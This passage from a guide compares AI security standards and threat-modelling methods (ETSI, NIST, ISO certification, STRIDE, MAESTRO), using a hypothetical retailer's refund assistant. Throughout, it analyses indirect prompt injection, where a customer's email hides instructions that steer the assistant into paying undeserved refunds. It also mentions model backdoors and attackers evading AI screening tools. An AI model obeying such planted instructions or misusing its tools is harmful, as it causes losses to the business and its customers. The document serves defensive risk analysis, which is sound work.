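Logging has a similar gap. System operators must log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities, but they are only advised to analyse the logs for security breaches and unexpected behaviour. A company could therefore meet the requirement by collecting logs and reading them only after a customer complains.

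ETSI also lets the operator decide how much detail to log. If the retailer's log shows only that order 5512 received a £50 refund, nobody can tell whether the refund was a generous decision or the result of a successful attack. The log needs to link the customer's email, the policy passages the software retrieved, the model's request and the refund code's response.

### What ETSI asks about suppliers, and what it leaves out

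The retailer depends on a model it didn't train, so the provisions on suppliers matter to it as much as those on its own work. It shall carry out due diligence on an external provider, and it should make sure that the provider follows the standard. "Should" is realistic here, since a retailer has little power over a large model company. If the retailer chooses a poorly documented model, it shall record why, assess the risk and add controls to compensate.

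One supply-chain provision requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others. This would help the retailer less, because it never receives the weights and so has no file to check. It has to depend on the contract and its own repeated tests.

The ETSI standard also names indirect prompt injection only once and never mentions AI agents, though these two subjects dominate OWASP's recent lists. The introduction gives indirect prompt injection as a reason why AI needs its own security standard. None of the 72 provisions names it, though the requirement to design systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks" and "unexpected inputs" clearly covers it. A developer at the retailer could therefore read the whole standard without learning that a customer's email might contain instructions to the model.

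More specific guidance is coming, but it may not fill this gap. In its January announcement, ETSI (2026) promised a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI. ETSI listed deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright as planned subjects, but not prompt injection or agents.

ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after an organisation has applied the standard's baseline controls.

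### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary and gives organisations a method for making decisions about AI risk. It divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. Mapping a risk means working out what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. Measuring the risk means testing and tracking it, and managing it means deciding what to do and then doing it.

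At the retailer, Govern would mean that a named person has the authority to approve the refund tool. Under Map, the team would write down that strangers' emails reach the model. Under Measure, it would attack the assistant and record how often the attacks succeed. If 3% succeed, the retailer might decide under Manage to keep the tool with a £50 limit, add human approval or switch the tool off. NIST doesn't give a success rate above which a company has to act, so two retailers could follow the framework conscientiously and make opposite decisions.

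In June 2026 NIST still offered version 1.0 of the framework, with a notice that a revision was under way. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes needn't affect the framework's treatment of security. Misinformation is a possible exception, because OWASP uses that word for a model's own false statements, and it isn't clear whether NIST's revision will affect that meaning.

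NIST released the framework's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It names 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, grouped by the framework's four functions. One risk is information security, which includes prompt injection. Another is confabulation, NIST's word for confidently stated false output. Others concern privacy, intellectual property and information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

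NIST's list of actions is long because it is meant for organisations ranging from model companies to hospitals, and NIST expects each to choose the actions that fit its goals. The retailer can leave the weapons risk to the model company and focus on security, privacy and confabulation. The danger is that it can also skip the expensive actions, which ETSI's shorter list makes harder to do.

### Secure development, for the people who build models

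SP 800-218A covers how to build the software. NIST added this profile to its general guide to secure development, SP 800-218, in July 2024 to cover generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general-purpose models that people could also use for dangerous purposes. According to NIST, the profile identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them.

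Most of this is work for the model company, which holds the weights and the training data. The retailer could still use the profile to write questions for suppliers, such as who can change the weights and how the company would notice a change. The retailer would need to follow the practices itself only if it trained the model further on its own data.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

Many companies already base their security programmes on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which is not specific to AI. Version 2.0 sets out the results a security programme should achieve under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, IR 8596) describes what AI changes about each of those results.

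They cover three areas of AI security. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, such as the refund assistant. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, perhaps to write more convincing fraudulent emails to the retailer's finance department. A company that has no AI of its own still needs to think about Thwart.

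The draft ranks the results by priority, which could help a small security team decide where to begin. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists the levels as 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational. The label "foundational" is unfortunate because it sounds like the place to start. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, so a company without one should begin with the CSF.

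NIST expects to rewrite the draft profile, so a supplier's claim to comply with it applies only to the current text. NIST called that text a preliminary draft, a stage before the "initial public draft", and took comments on it until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a workshop that month discussed how stable the profile would be over time and the need for consistent AI terms and worked use cases. NIST held three more online sessions in April and May. In November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

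### The planned control overlays

NIST's most detailed AI project starts from SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue has more than a thousand entries, counting optional additions, and leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review users' access. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. It selects the relevant controls, changes or adds to them where necessary, and can fill in the blanks. An overlay for AI agents, for instance, might require a monthly review of access and explain what counts as an agent's "access".

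NIST plans overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The generative AI and single-agent overlays would suit the retailer best, but neither exists yet. In early December 2026 the project's page had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The predictive AI overlay is the furthest along, but it is of little use for a refund assistant because predictive AI only classifies or forecasts.

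| NIST document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risks of all kinds | Final, January 2023; under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Applying that framework to generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
| Secure development profile (SP 800-218A) | Building generative AI models securely | Final, July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Adding AI to an existing security programme | Preliminary draft, December 2025; comments under review in November 2026 |
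| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Choosing detailed controls | Concept paper and an outline for predictive AI; no generative AI overlay by early December 2026 |

### Why NIST now writes "SI"

NIST's website may no longer list these projects under the names they had a few months ago. The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order applies to websites, reports, official letters and policy documents, but does not change the wording of statutes.

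The order defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. In NIST's usage, the retailer's refund assistant is therefore an SI system, and so is a program that sorts CVs. AI companies normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds, so a manager who sees "Super Intelligence Systems" in a title could easily conclude that the document is about some future machine and put it aside.

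On 20 October NIST renamed the overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST did not change its earlier publications, so the COSIS page describes a use case for "predictive SI" and links to an outline about "predictive AI". The page for the Cyber AI Profile is now headed "Cyber SI Profile", but the draft keeps its old title.

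Document numbers are a better guide than titles, but they sometimes change. IR 8596 and SP 800-53 have kept their numbers, while the draft successor to the attack taxonomy AI 100-2 is numbered SP 2400-102, so anyone who searches under the old number may miss it. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

The order binds only the federal executive branch, and even there Giella found agencies using both terms on the same page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". ETSI and ISO also use "AI". A company that works with American and European documents needs to search for both terms. Any contract that cites a NIST document should give the document's number and date.

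### Comparing the two on permissions

ETSI and NIST work differently, as the refund assistant's permissions show. ETSI sets a one-sentence requirement, worded with "shall". When an AI system interacts with other systems or data, its developers and operators must give it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risk of those permissions.

The first half of that requirement is weaker than it looks, because the retailer decides what the assistant's functions are. If one of them is issuing refunds, the assistant needs permission to do so. David C's rule of thumb is stricter, since it would remove the refund feature. A company could meet the ETSI provision and still break his rule, even though his agency's guidelines helped to shape the standard.

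Still, the provision does exclude many permissions. The refund tool doesn't need to pay money into a new bank account, change prices or read staff records, so its account shouldn't be able to. The risk assessment then has to cover what the tool can still do. If the only limit were £50 per refund, a gang that had placed 400 orders could take £20,000 in an afternoon. If the retailer also capped automatic refunds at £2,000 a day, the gang could take no more than that before staff had a chance to notice. On busy days, some honest customers would have to wait for a person to approve their refunds.

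NIST has no single equivalent. The AI Risk Management Framework has no specific provision on permissions, which would fall under its general aim of making systems "secure and resilient". Under the CSF, an organisation should set out permissions in a policy, enforce and review them, and apply both least privilege and separation of duties. SP 800-53 has the most detailed text. Its AC-6 control limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. Optional additions to AC-6 include regular reviews of who has which privileges.

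These documents contain useful measures that ETSI's sentence lacks. Separation of duties, for example, would stop one component from both judging a refund request and paying it. Regular reviews would catch a tool that the assistant needed for last year's Christmas sale but no longer uses. ETSI requires reassessing the risks when someone changes a setting, but an old, unchanged permission wouldn't trigger this.

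However, NIST wrote AC-6 with employees and conventional software in mind, and the control is hard to apply to a model. When the assistant reads a customer's email and requests a refund, it isn't obvious whom it is acting for. If it acts for the customer, it shouldn't be able to issue refunds. If it acts for the retailer, it is the "confused deputy" that David C describes. NIST could settle the question in its overlay for single agents, but it hasn't published a draft.

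In the meantime, the retailer can adopt ETSI's sentence as its rule and follow AC-6 to apply it. It would list what each tool can do, remove any permission the tool's functions do not need, record who approved the remaining permissions and set a date to review them.

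## What can an organisation be certified against, and what does a certificate show?

A retailer's customers cannot tell whether it follows ETSI's rule on permissions carefully, but a certificate from an outside auditor could give them some evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main certifiable standard for managing AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 is its counterpart for information security.

### How an audit works

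The rules for auditing management systems come from another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to quality and environmental certificates as well as AI ones. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary from an accreditation body, a company applies for a certificate and states which sites, units and activities it wants covered. The certifier then settles this scope after discussing it with the company. A company can therefore seek a certificate for one office and leave out the rest of the business.

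The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether people do what the documents describe. At the retailer, they might pick several changes to the system prompt and ask who approved each one.

Auditors see only a sample, and they must disclose this in their report. Suppose the retailer made 1,000 changes to its AI systems in a year, 50 of them without approval. An auditor who checked 20 changes at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 50. If a company has many sites doing the same work, the certifier may visit only some of them.

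When auditors find that a company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They must not suggest the cause or the remedy, which the company has to work out for itself. TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification process* (2026), which covers quality management and several other subjects but not AI, gives clients six weeks to do this. The company has to close every major nonconformity before it can be certified, but needs only a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

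The auditors return for yearly surveillance visits and carry out a recertification audit before the three-year certificate expires. TÜV NORD may also visit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint or a serious incident. Its clients must report major changes to their management system before each planned audit, but a new version of the model behind a chatbot might not count as a major change.

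Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In India, NABCB (2026) requires certifiers of AI management systems to meet both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules specific to AI. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles AI. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, so for 19 months certifiers had no published international standard specific to this work. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the UK's standards body, BSI, still described certification of AI management systems as a new market.

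### Certificates for organisations and certificates for products

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, rather than its individual AI systems. On its page for the standard, ISO (2023) contrasts this approach with "looking at the details of specific AI applications". Similarly, a kettle factory can hold a certificate for how it manages quality, while each model of kettle goes through its own electrical safety tests.

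Product certifiers work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and assess the product against requirements written for it. According to ISO, a scheme for certifying AI products can include an ISO/IEC 42006 audit as one part. The management audit alone doesn't involve testing a chatbot by attacking it, and IAS notes that it isn't a legal compliance audit either.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

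India adopted the standard unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) contains the full text. Europe has adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published in May. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | An example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role and the purpose of its AI systems, and set the scope | Decide whether the scope includes the refund assistant |
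| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name the manager who reports to the directors on AI |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls | Decide how much loss from bad refunds is acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | Train the employees who review large refunds |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess risks when something significant changes | Repeat the assessment before raising the £50 limit |
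| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and hold management reviews | Show the directors how many refunds were wrong |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Find out why a thief got a refund, then fix the cause |

Clause 6 matters most for security. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk, and compares the results with those criteria. It then chooses controls, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the residual risk. The organisation also has to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, for example if the assistant wrongly refuses a customer's refund. An auditor can check that the retailer has risk criteria and uses them, but the retailer decides whether £50 is a sensible limit.

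Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects including policies, data and suppliers. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. This makes an auditor's work easier, but the document may describe a weak measure. For example, one control requires the organisation to define and document its tests and the criteria for using them. The retailer could meet it with a written plan for the inadequate 20-email test.

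### How an organisation leaves a control out

An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It first decides which controls its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and explains why controls were included or excluded. An organisation might exclude a control because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and no law or contract requires it.

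The retailer might exclude the control on managing data for AI development because it doesn't train a model. The control on data quality would be harder to exclude because it also covers data used to operate a system, such as the returns policy.

The exclusions are a weak point because they depend on the organisation's own risk assessment. If nobody at the retailer has thought of malicious instructions in emails, the team won't see a need for a control against them, and won't be reminded by reading Annex A, which has no specific control for them. A good auditor might raise the question anyway. Outsiders may be unable to check for the gap, because the organisation only has to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

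### How much of the standard concerns attacks?

None of the 38 controls contains the word "security". Annex B, which gives guidance on applying them, names data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion in two places. Annex C mentions data poisoning once more, among possible sources of risk. The standard does not mention prompt injection.

This gap is partly deliberate. Annex D recommends ISO/IEC 27001 to organisations that want to treat security as systematically as they treat AI. The two standards share a structure, so a company can run them as one management system. ISO/IEC 27001 also uses a statement of applicability, but its 93 controls deal directly with security, including access rights, logging and backups. ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets rules for its certifiers, intended to make their audits competent, consistent and impartial (ISO, 2024).

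An ISO/IEC 27001 audit at the retailer might reveal that the refund tool's account can also change prices. But none of the standard's 93 controls is specific to AI, so the company could still overlook the risk that a malicious email triggers actions within the tool's permissions. Even with both certificates, the company would still have this gap if neither risk assessment covered prompt injection.

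ISO/IEC 27090 does cover it. ISO began work on this guidance in 2022 and published it on 14 October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. ISO27001security reports that the standard has about a page on each of at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with advice on detecting and mitigating them. An annex matches the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk.

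The same reviewer objects that the guidance focuses on deliberate attacks and largely ignores accidents and insiders. Accidents arguably belong in other documents. Neglecting insiders is harder to defend, because an employee with access to the retailer's policy documents could mislead the assistant without using hidden text.

An organisation cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 27090, but the standard can still affect what an auditor checks. ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to add controls from other sources, so the retailer could include measures against prompt injection from ISO/IEC 27090 in its statement of applicability, which the auditor could then check.

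### A certificate for a head office

Suppose the retailer decides to buy a customer-service chatbot instead of building one. A supplier sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that is in date and was issued by an accredited certifier. Its scope is "management of AI activities at head office", but the engineers who build the chatbot work in another city, and the certificate doesn't mention the product.

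| What the retailer may conclude | What remains unknown about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor found a working AI management system at head office | Whether the engineers in the other city follow it |
| Head office has a method for assessing AI risks | Whether anyone has used it to assess this chatbot |
| A manager approved the plan for treating risks and accepted what remained | What those remaining risks are, and whether the retailer would accept them |
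| The supplier gave reasons for the controls it left out | Which controls it left out, and whether the reasons apply to this product |
| The supplier had closed any major nonconformities before it got the certificate | Which minor ones are still open, and what has changed since |
| Auditors should return at least once each calendar year | How often a malicious email succeeds against the current version |

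If the certificate's scope were widened to cover the chatbot and its engineers, the retailer could reasonably conclude that the supplier had assessed the product's risks and was monitoring it, but the certificate would still not show how often attacks succeed. The supplier might be able to widen the scope before recertification, since certifiers such as TÜV NORD offer extension audits.

### Schemes that look more closely at the system

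The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more detailed than Annex A. It has more than six times as many entries, and one of its domains covers model security. The Alliance runs an assurance programme for it called STAR for AI. At the first level, a supplier answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers. Outside auditors are involved only at a higher level, so a supplier "listed in STAR" may have had no independent check. The published answers still let the retailer compare two suppliers control by control, which it can't do with two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

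ETSI has planned a conformity assessment document, TS 104 216, for its baseline standard. In January 2026, WiredGov listed it as still in development. Without a common method, one assessor might accept 20 test emails while another requires 300.

That same month, ETSI published a different kind of method in TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). It describes how to turn a general requirement into measurements that software collects and compares with set thresholds. An assessor can use the results to grant or revoke the system's conformity status. A company can use the method to assess itself, bring in an outside assessor or seek certification. ETSI contrasts the method with management systems, which deal with an organisation's processes. An annex applies it to leaks of personal data from a support-ticket assistant.

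The retailer might use software to ask the assistant 200 test questions every night and count the replies that reveal another customer's address. If the model company released a worse version on Tuesday, the retailer could know by Wednesday, while a surveillance auditor might not arrive for another ten months. However, the software can detect only the failures that somebody has written a test for, so a new kind of attack could succeed all week while every measurement stayed within its threshold.

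ETSI acknowledges that the EU's AI Act doesn't require this method, but expects future European standards to require some form of continuous assessment. ETSI has an interest in that prediction because it has just published a method for such assessment.

### Are certificates worth having?

Without a certificate, the retailer might have only the salesperson's word that the supplier manages its AI properly. A small company can't send auditors to every supplier, but one certification audit can serve all of a supplier's customers. The annual visits also give the supplier's managers a reason to keep monitoring the system after launch, because an outside auditor will ask for the records.

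Common rules for certifiers make certificates easier to compare. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and an annex sets requirements for audit time. These should make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter, easier audits. But certificates are still less comparable than buyers may assume. Each company proposes its own scope, sets its own risk criteria and justifies its own exclusions, so two suppliers with identical certificates could have accepted very different risks.

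The company also chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. It helps to have someone else review the auditors' findings, but that person works for the same certifier. A small supplier may lack a certificate because it can't afford an audit that a larger supplier can, even if its chatbot is better built than the larger supplier's.

There also seems to be little evidence that certified companies suffer fewer attacks. ISO, which sells the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for 225 Swiss francs, lists "cost savings and efficiency gains" among its benefits but gives no figures for them or for security incidents.

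The retailer could still reasonably prefer a supplier whose certificate covers the chatbot to a similar supplier without one. But skipping its own test emails because of the certificate would be a mistake, since the auditors may never have sent the chatbot any.

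## How does a threat model show which parts of a framework apply?

Before the retailer can write useful test emails, it has to know what an attacker might want from its assistant and how the assistant could fail. It can't get this from a published framework, because the framework was written without knowledge of its system. The retailer needs a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a particular system, how, and what its owner will do about it.

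*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Shostack, a consultant who teaches threat modeling, keeps technical terms out of the questions so that people outside security can answer them.

The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and marks the places where trust changes. It lists the threats at those places, rates them and chooses a response to each. Then it tests the responses and repeats the exercise when the system changes.

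*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), written for colleagues at Microsoft, defines a threat as anything that could happen, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. At the retailer, an undeserved refund is a threat, the model's inability to separate instructions from data is a vulnerability, and sending the malicious email is an attack. A refund that the assistant pays by mistake is also a threat under this definition.

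### Drawing the refund assistant

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, with boxes for people, programs and data stores, and arrows for the data that passes between them. The retailer's diagram would include these arrows.

| Data flow | Who can influence what it carries |
|---|---|
| Support inbox to prompt | Anyone with an email address |
| Returns policy to prompt | Employees who can edit the policy |
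| System prompt to prompt | The assistant's developers |
| Prompt to the model company, and its output back | Customers, policy editors, developers and the model company |
| Model's refund request to refund code | The same people, through the model's output |
| Refund code to payment system | The same people, within the limits in the code |
| Call centre to payment system | Call-centre employees |

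Trust changes wherever data from less trusted people reaches a component with more power. This is obvious at the inbox but easier to miss at the arrow from the model to the refund code, because the request arrives in the correct format from the retailer's own software. But a stranger's email may have determined the request's contents, so the refund code should trust the request no more than it would trust the email.

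Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore recommends treating prompt assembly as a "first-class security boundary". It also advises teams to draw the system as it operates, which may differ from the design documents. The retailer's design might describe an assistant that reads "order queries", while the real one reads everything that reaches the inbox, including attached photographs.

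### Finding threats with STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft used to ask its product teams to brainstorm threats from a diagram, but found that they did much better with some structure. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the resulting method, "STRIDE per element", as usable by non-experts. The team considers which of the six kinds of threat could occur at each part of the diagram.

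Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapted the categories for AI. The last column below gives their versions.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the retailer | STRIDE-AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief writes as the customer who placed an order | A fake service poses as a trusted model |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the returns policy | Poisoned training data or a poisoned model |
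| Repudiation | Acting without leaving proof | The log doesn't link a refund to an email | Nobody can trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | One customer receives another's address | Questioning a model to recover its training data |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of long emails use up the budget | Inputs that consume excessive computing power |
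| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A customer's email triggers a refund | Bypassing the model's safety rules |

The AI versions are good reminders but narrower than the original categories. If the retailer used only the last column, it could miss the thief who poses as a customer, or an address that leaks from the order database, because that leak involves no training data. It would do better to use the AI versions alongside the original categories than in place of them.

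The old categories also fit prompt injection surprisingly well. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of elevation of privilege include a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user, which is close to what happens when the assistant pays a thief. However, a team will only think to put a malicious email in that category if someone already knows, perhaps from OWASP's list, that text in an email can act as an instruction.

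Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that the categories overlap. The overlap is harmless while a team is looking for threats, but it can mislead a team that uses the category to pick a remedy. If the hidden text is written as if it came from the retailer's head office, someone might classify the email as spoofing and recommend stronger customer logins. Stronger logins would not stop a thief who has a real account and a real order.

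### Comparing attacks with a tree

An attack tree starts from one thing an attacker wants and branches into the ways of getting it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, distinguishes two kinds of branching. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, so the goal costs the attacker as much as the cheapest branch. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch, so the costs add up.

Suppose a thief wants a £50 refund that the retailer doesn't owe. The costs here are invented and include the value of the thief's time.

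| Way to get the refund | Steps, all of them necessary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to the assistant | Say that the parcel never arrived (£2) | £2 |
| Send a malicious email | Learn how the assistant handles refunds (£20), then write emails until one works (£30) | £50 |
| Bribe an employee | Find a willing one (£100), then pay (£400) | £500 |

The cheapest way for the thief to get the refund costs £2 and doesn't involve AI. A retailer that spent its whole budget on detecting hidden text would leave this route open. Schneier similarly noticed that people worried about the length of the encryption keys in PGP, an email encryption program, although an attacker could much more easily record what the victim typed.

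The tree can also show what a new defence would achieve. If the refund code checks the courier's delivery record before paying, lying might cost £60, because the thief would have to make a parcel actually go missing. The malicious email is then the cheapest attack, at £50. If a further defence raises the cost of the email attack to £80, the thief has to spend at least £60 to gain £50.

These figures are for a single refund, though. A gang that finds an email that works can resend it at almost no cost, so over 400 orders the original £50 comes to about 12p per refund. There is also always a chance that the tree leaves out an attack, as Schneier admits. He suggests giving it to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary.

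### What has to change for generative AI?

Microsoft advises teams to consider accidents as well as attacks, because users may trust a confident answer or use the system for something its designers never intended. Models also perform unevenly across languages and dialects. Even without an attacker, a customer who writes to the retailer in Welsh might get a worse account of the returns policy than one who writes in English.

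It also recommends deciding early what the system must never do, whatever the benefit. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never send money to a new bank account or refund an order that the sender didn't place. Ordinary code can enforce both rules. Microsoft recommends rethinking any feature that the team can't defend without unacceptable harm to someone.

The same article exaggerates how much AI differs from traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that defences can remove risks completely. Shostack lists accepting a risk as a normal response, along with reducing it, eliminating it or transferring it to someone else. As early as 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg thought it reasonable in many cases not to address denial of service. With generative AI, though, a team will probably have to accept some risk in the most important part of the system, where the model decides what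 to do.

### MAESTRO, a method for agents

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but doesn't cover agents that learn, act unpredictably or interact with one another. His alternative, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), was published by the Cloud Security Alliance. It divides a system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

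| Layer | One of the threats listed | Where the retailer would look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger in the model | The model company's assurances |
| 2. Data operations | Malicious content in the documents a model retrieves | The search index for the returns policy |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in a software library | The library that connects the model to its tools |
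| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Attackers moving from one server to another | The servers that run the assistant |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Private data exposed in logs | The assistant's logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Attackers evading an AI security tool | Any AI that screens incoming email |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | An agent manipulated into misusing its tools | The refund tool |

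The method has six steps. The team divides its system into the layers, looks for threats within each layer, and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. It then rates the threats, plans its defences, and puts them in place while watching for new threats. In Huang's example of a threat that crosses layers, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the model at its next update.

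The search across layers is the most useful addition, because someone who examined the inbox and the refund tool separately might see nothing wrong with either. But the lists need a lot of pruning. The seventh layer alone has 13 threats, including fake reviews in a marketplace for agents, and the retailer doesn't use one. None of the seven lists names prompt injection, which Huang mentions only later, in a passage on conversational agents. He also tells readers to rate threats with a risk matrix but doesn't supply one.

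Huang runs a company that offers training and consulting on generative AI, and his article doesn't test MAESTRO against STRIDE. For one assistant with one tool, a team would probably find as much with STRIDE and a careful diagram as with MAESTRO, and with less work. MAESTRO is more useful to a company whose agents give one another instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for public review in June, expands the seven layers to ten, so a team that has already used the first version may have to rearrange its results.

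### ETSI's requirements for threat modelling

Frameworks help a team find threats, and some also require the team to look for them. Provision 5.1.3-1 of the ETSI standard requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. They should review their threat models regularly and include attacks specific to AI.

ETSI's examples of such attacks are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data). All three involve training data, which the retailer doesn't have. If its team started from these examples, it would spend its first meeting on attacks it can do little about.

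The related provisions are more useful to the retailer. One requires developers to manage the risk from abilities that a system doesn't need, such as reading images in an application that uses only text. Attackers can hide instructions in images, so the retailer has to decide whether the assistant needs customers' photographs of damaged goods. If employees look at those photographs anyway, the retailer's software can remove them before the email reaches the model.

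Another provision requires operators to choose controls in line with the company's risk tolerance, weighing factors such as cost. An operator therefore has to decide which risks it has and how much they matter before it can apply the standard properly.

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers to tell system operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell end-users. Prompt injection is such a threat. ETSI recommends "detailed descriptions" of the risks, but the retailer's end-users include its customers, and some of them may be thieves who could use those details. The retailer could warn customers that the assistant may make mistakes or be misled, without explaining how to mislead it.

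The last two provisions are recommendations. Operators should get assurance that outside companies can handle the risks those companies are responsible for, and both developers and operators should keep monitoring their infrastructure according to their risk appetite.

### Rating the threats

The most common way to rate a threat is to multiply its likelihood by its impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use the formula R = L × I, with both scales running from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means an attack needs significant resources and no public tools exist for it, while 5 means almost anyone could carry it out with automated tools. Impact runs from 1 for a negligible loss of quality to 5 for a catastrophe, such as a leak of personal data. They call a score of 20 or more critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

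The retailer might rate the malicious email 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for a score of 8. It might rate the disclosure of one customer's address to another 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 10. Both risks are medium. But if a second analyst rated the disclosure's likelihood as 1, its score would halve to 5 and the risk would become low, although the assistant hadn't changed. The ratings also only rank threats, so a likelihood of 4 doesn't mean twice as likely as 2.

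Microsoft objects to multiplying likelihood by impact for systems used on a massive scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day worldwide, yet its low likelihood pulls its score down. Microsoft would use impact to decide which threats to address first and likelihood to decide how to respond, because frequent failures need automatic controls while people can handle rare ones.

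The argument from scale doesn't apply to a retailer that receives 2,000 emails a day, because a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once every 16 months. But attackers choose what they send, so they may easily cause a failure that ordinary customers almost never trigger. The retailer would therefore be wise to examine the address leak first, even though the scores are similar, and to put automatic limits on refunds.

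### Following one malicious email

Once the team has identified the threat from the malicious email, it can pick out the relevant entries in each framework.

| Stage | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|
| Data flow | Support inbox to prompt, to model, to refund code, to payment system |
| Threat | A customer's email makes the assistant refund an order that doesn't qualify |
| OWASP entry | Prompt injection (first) and excessive agency (third) |
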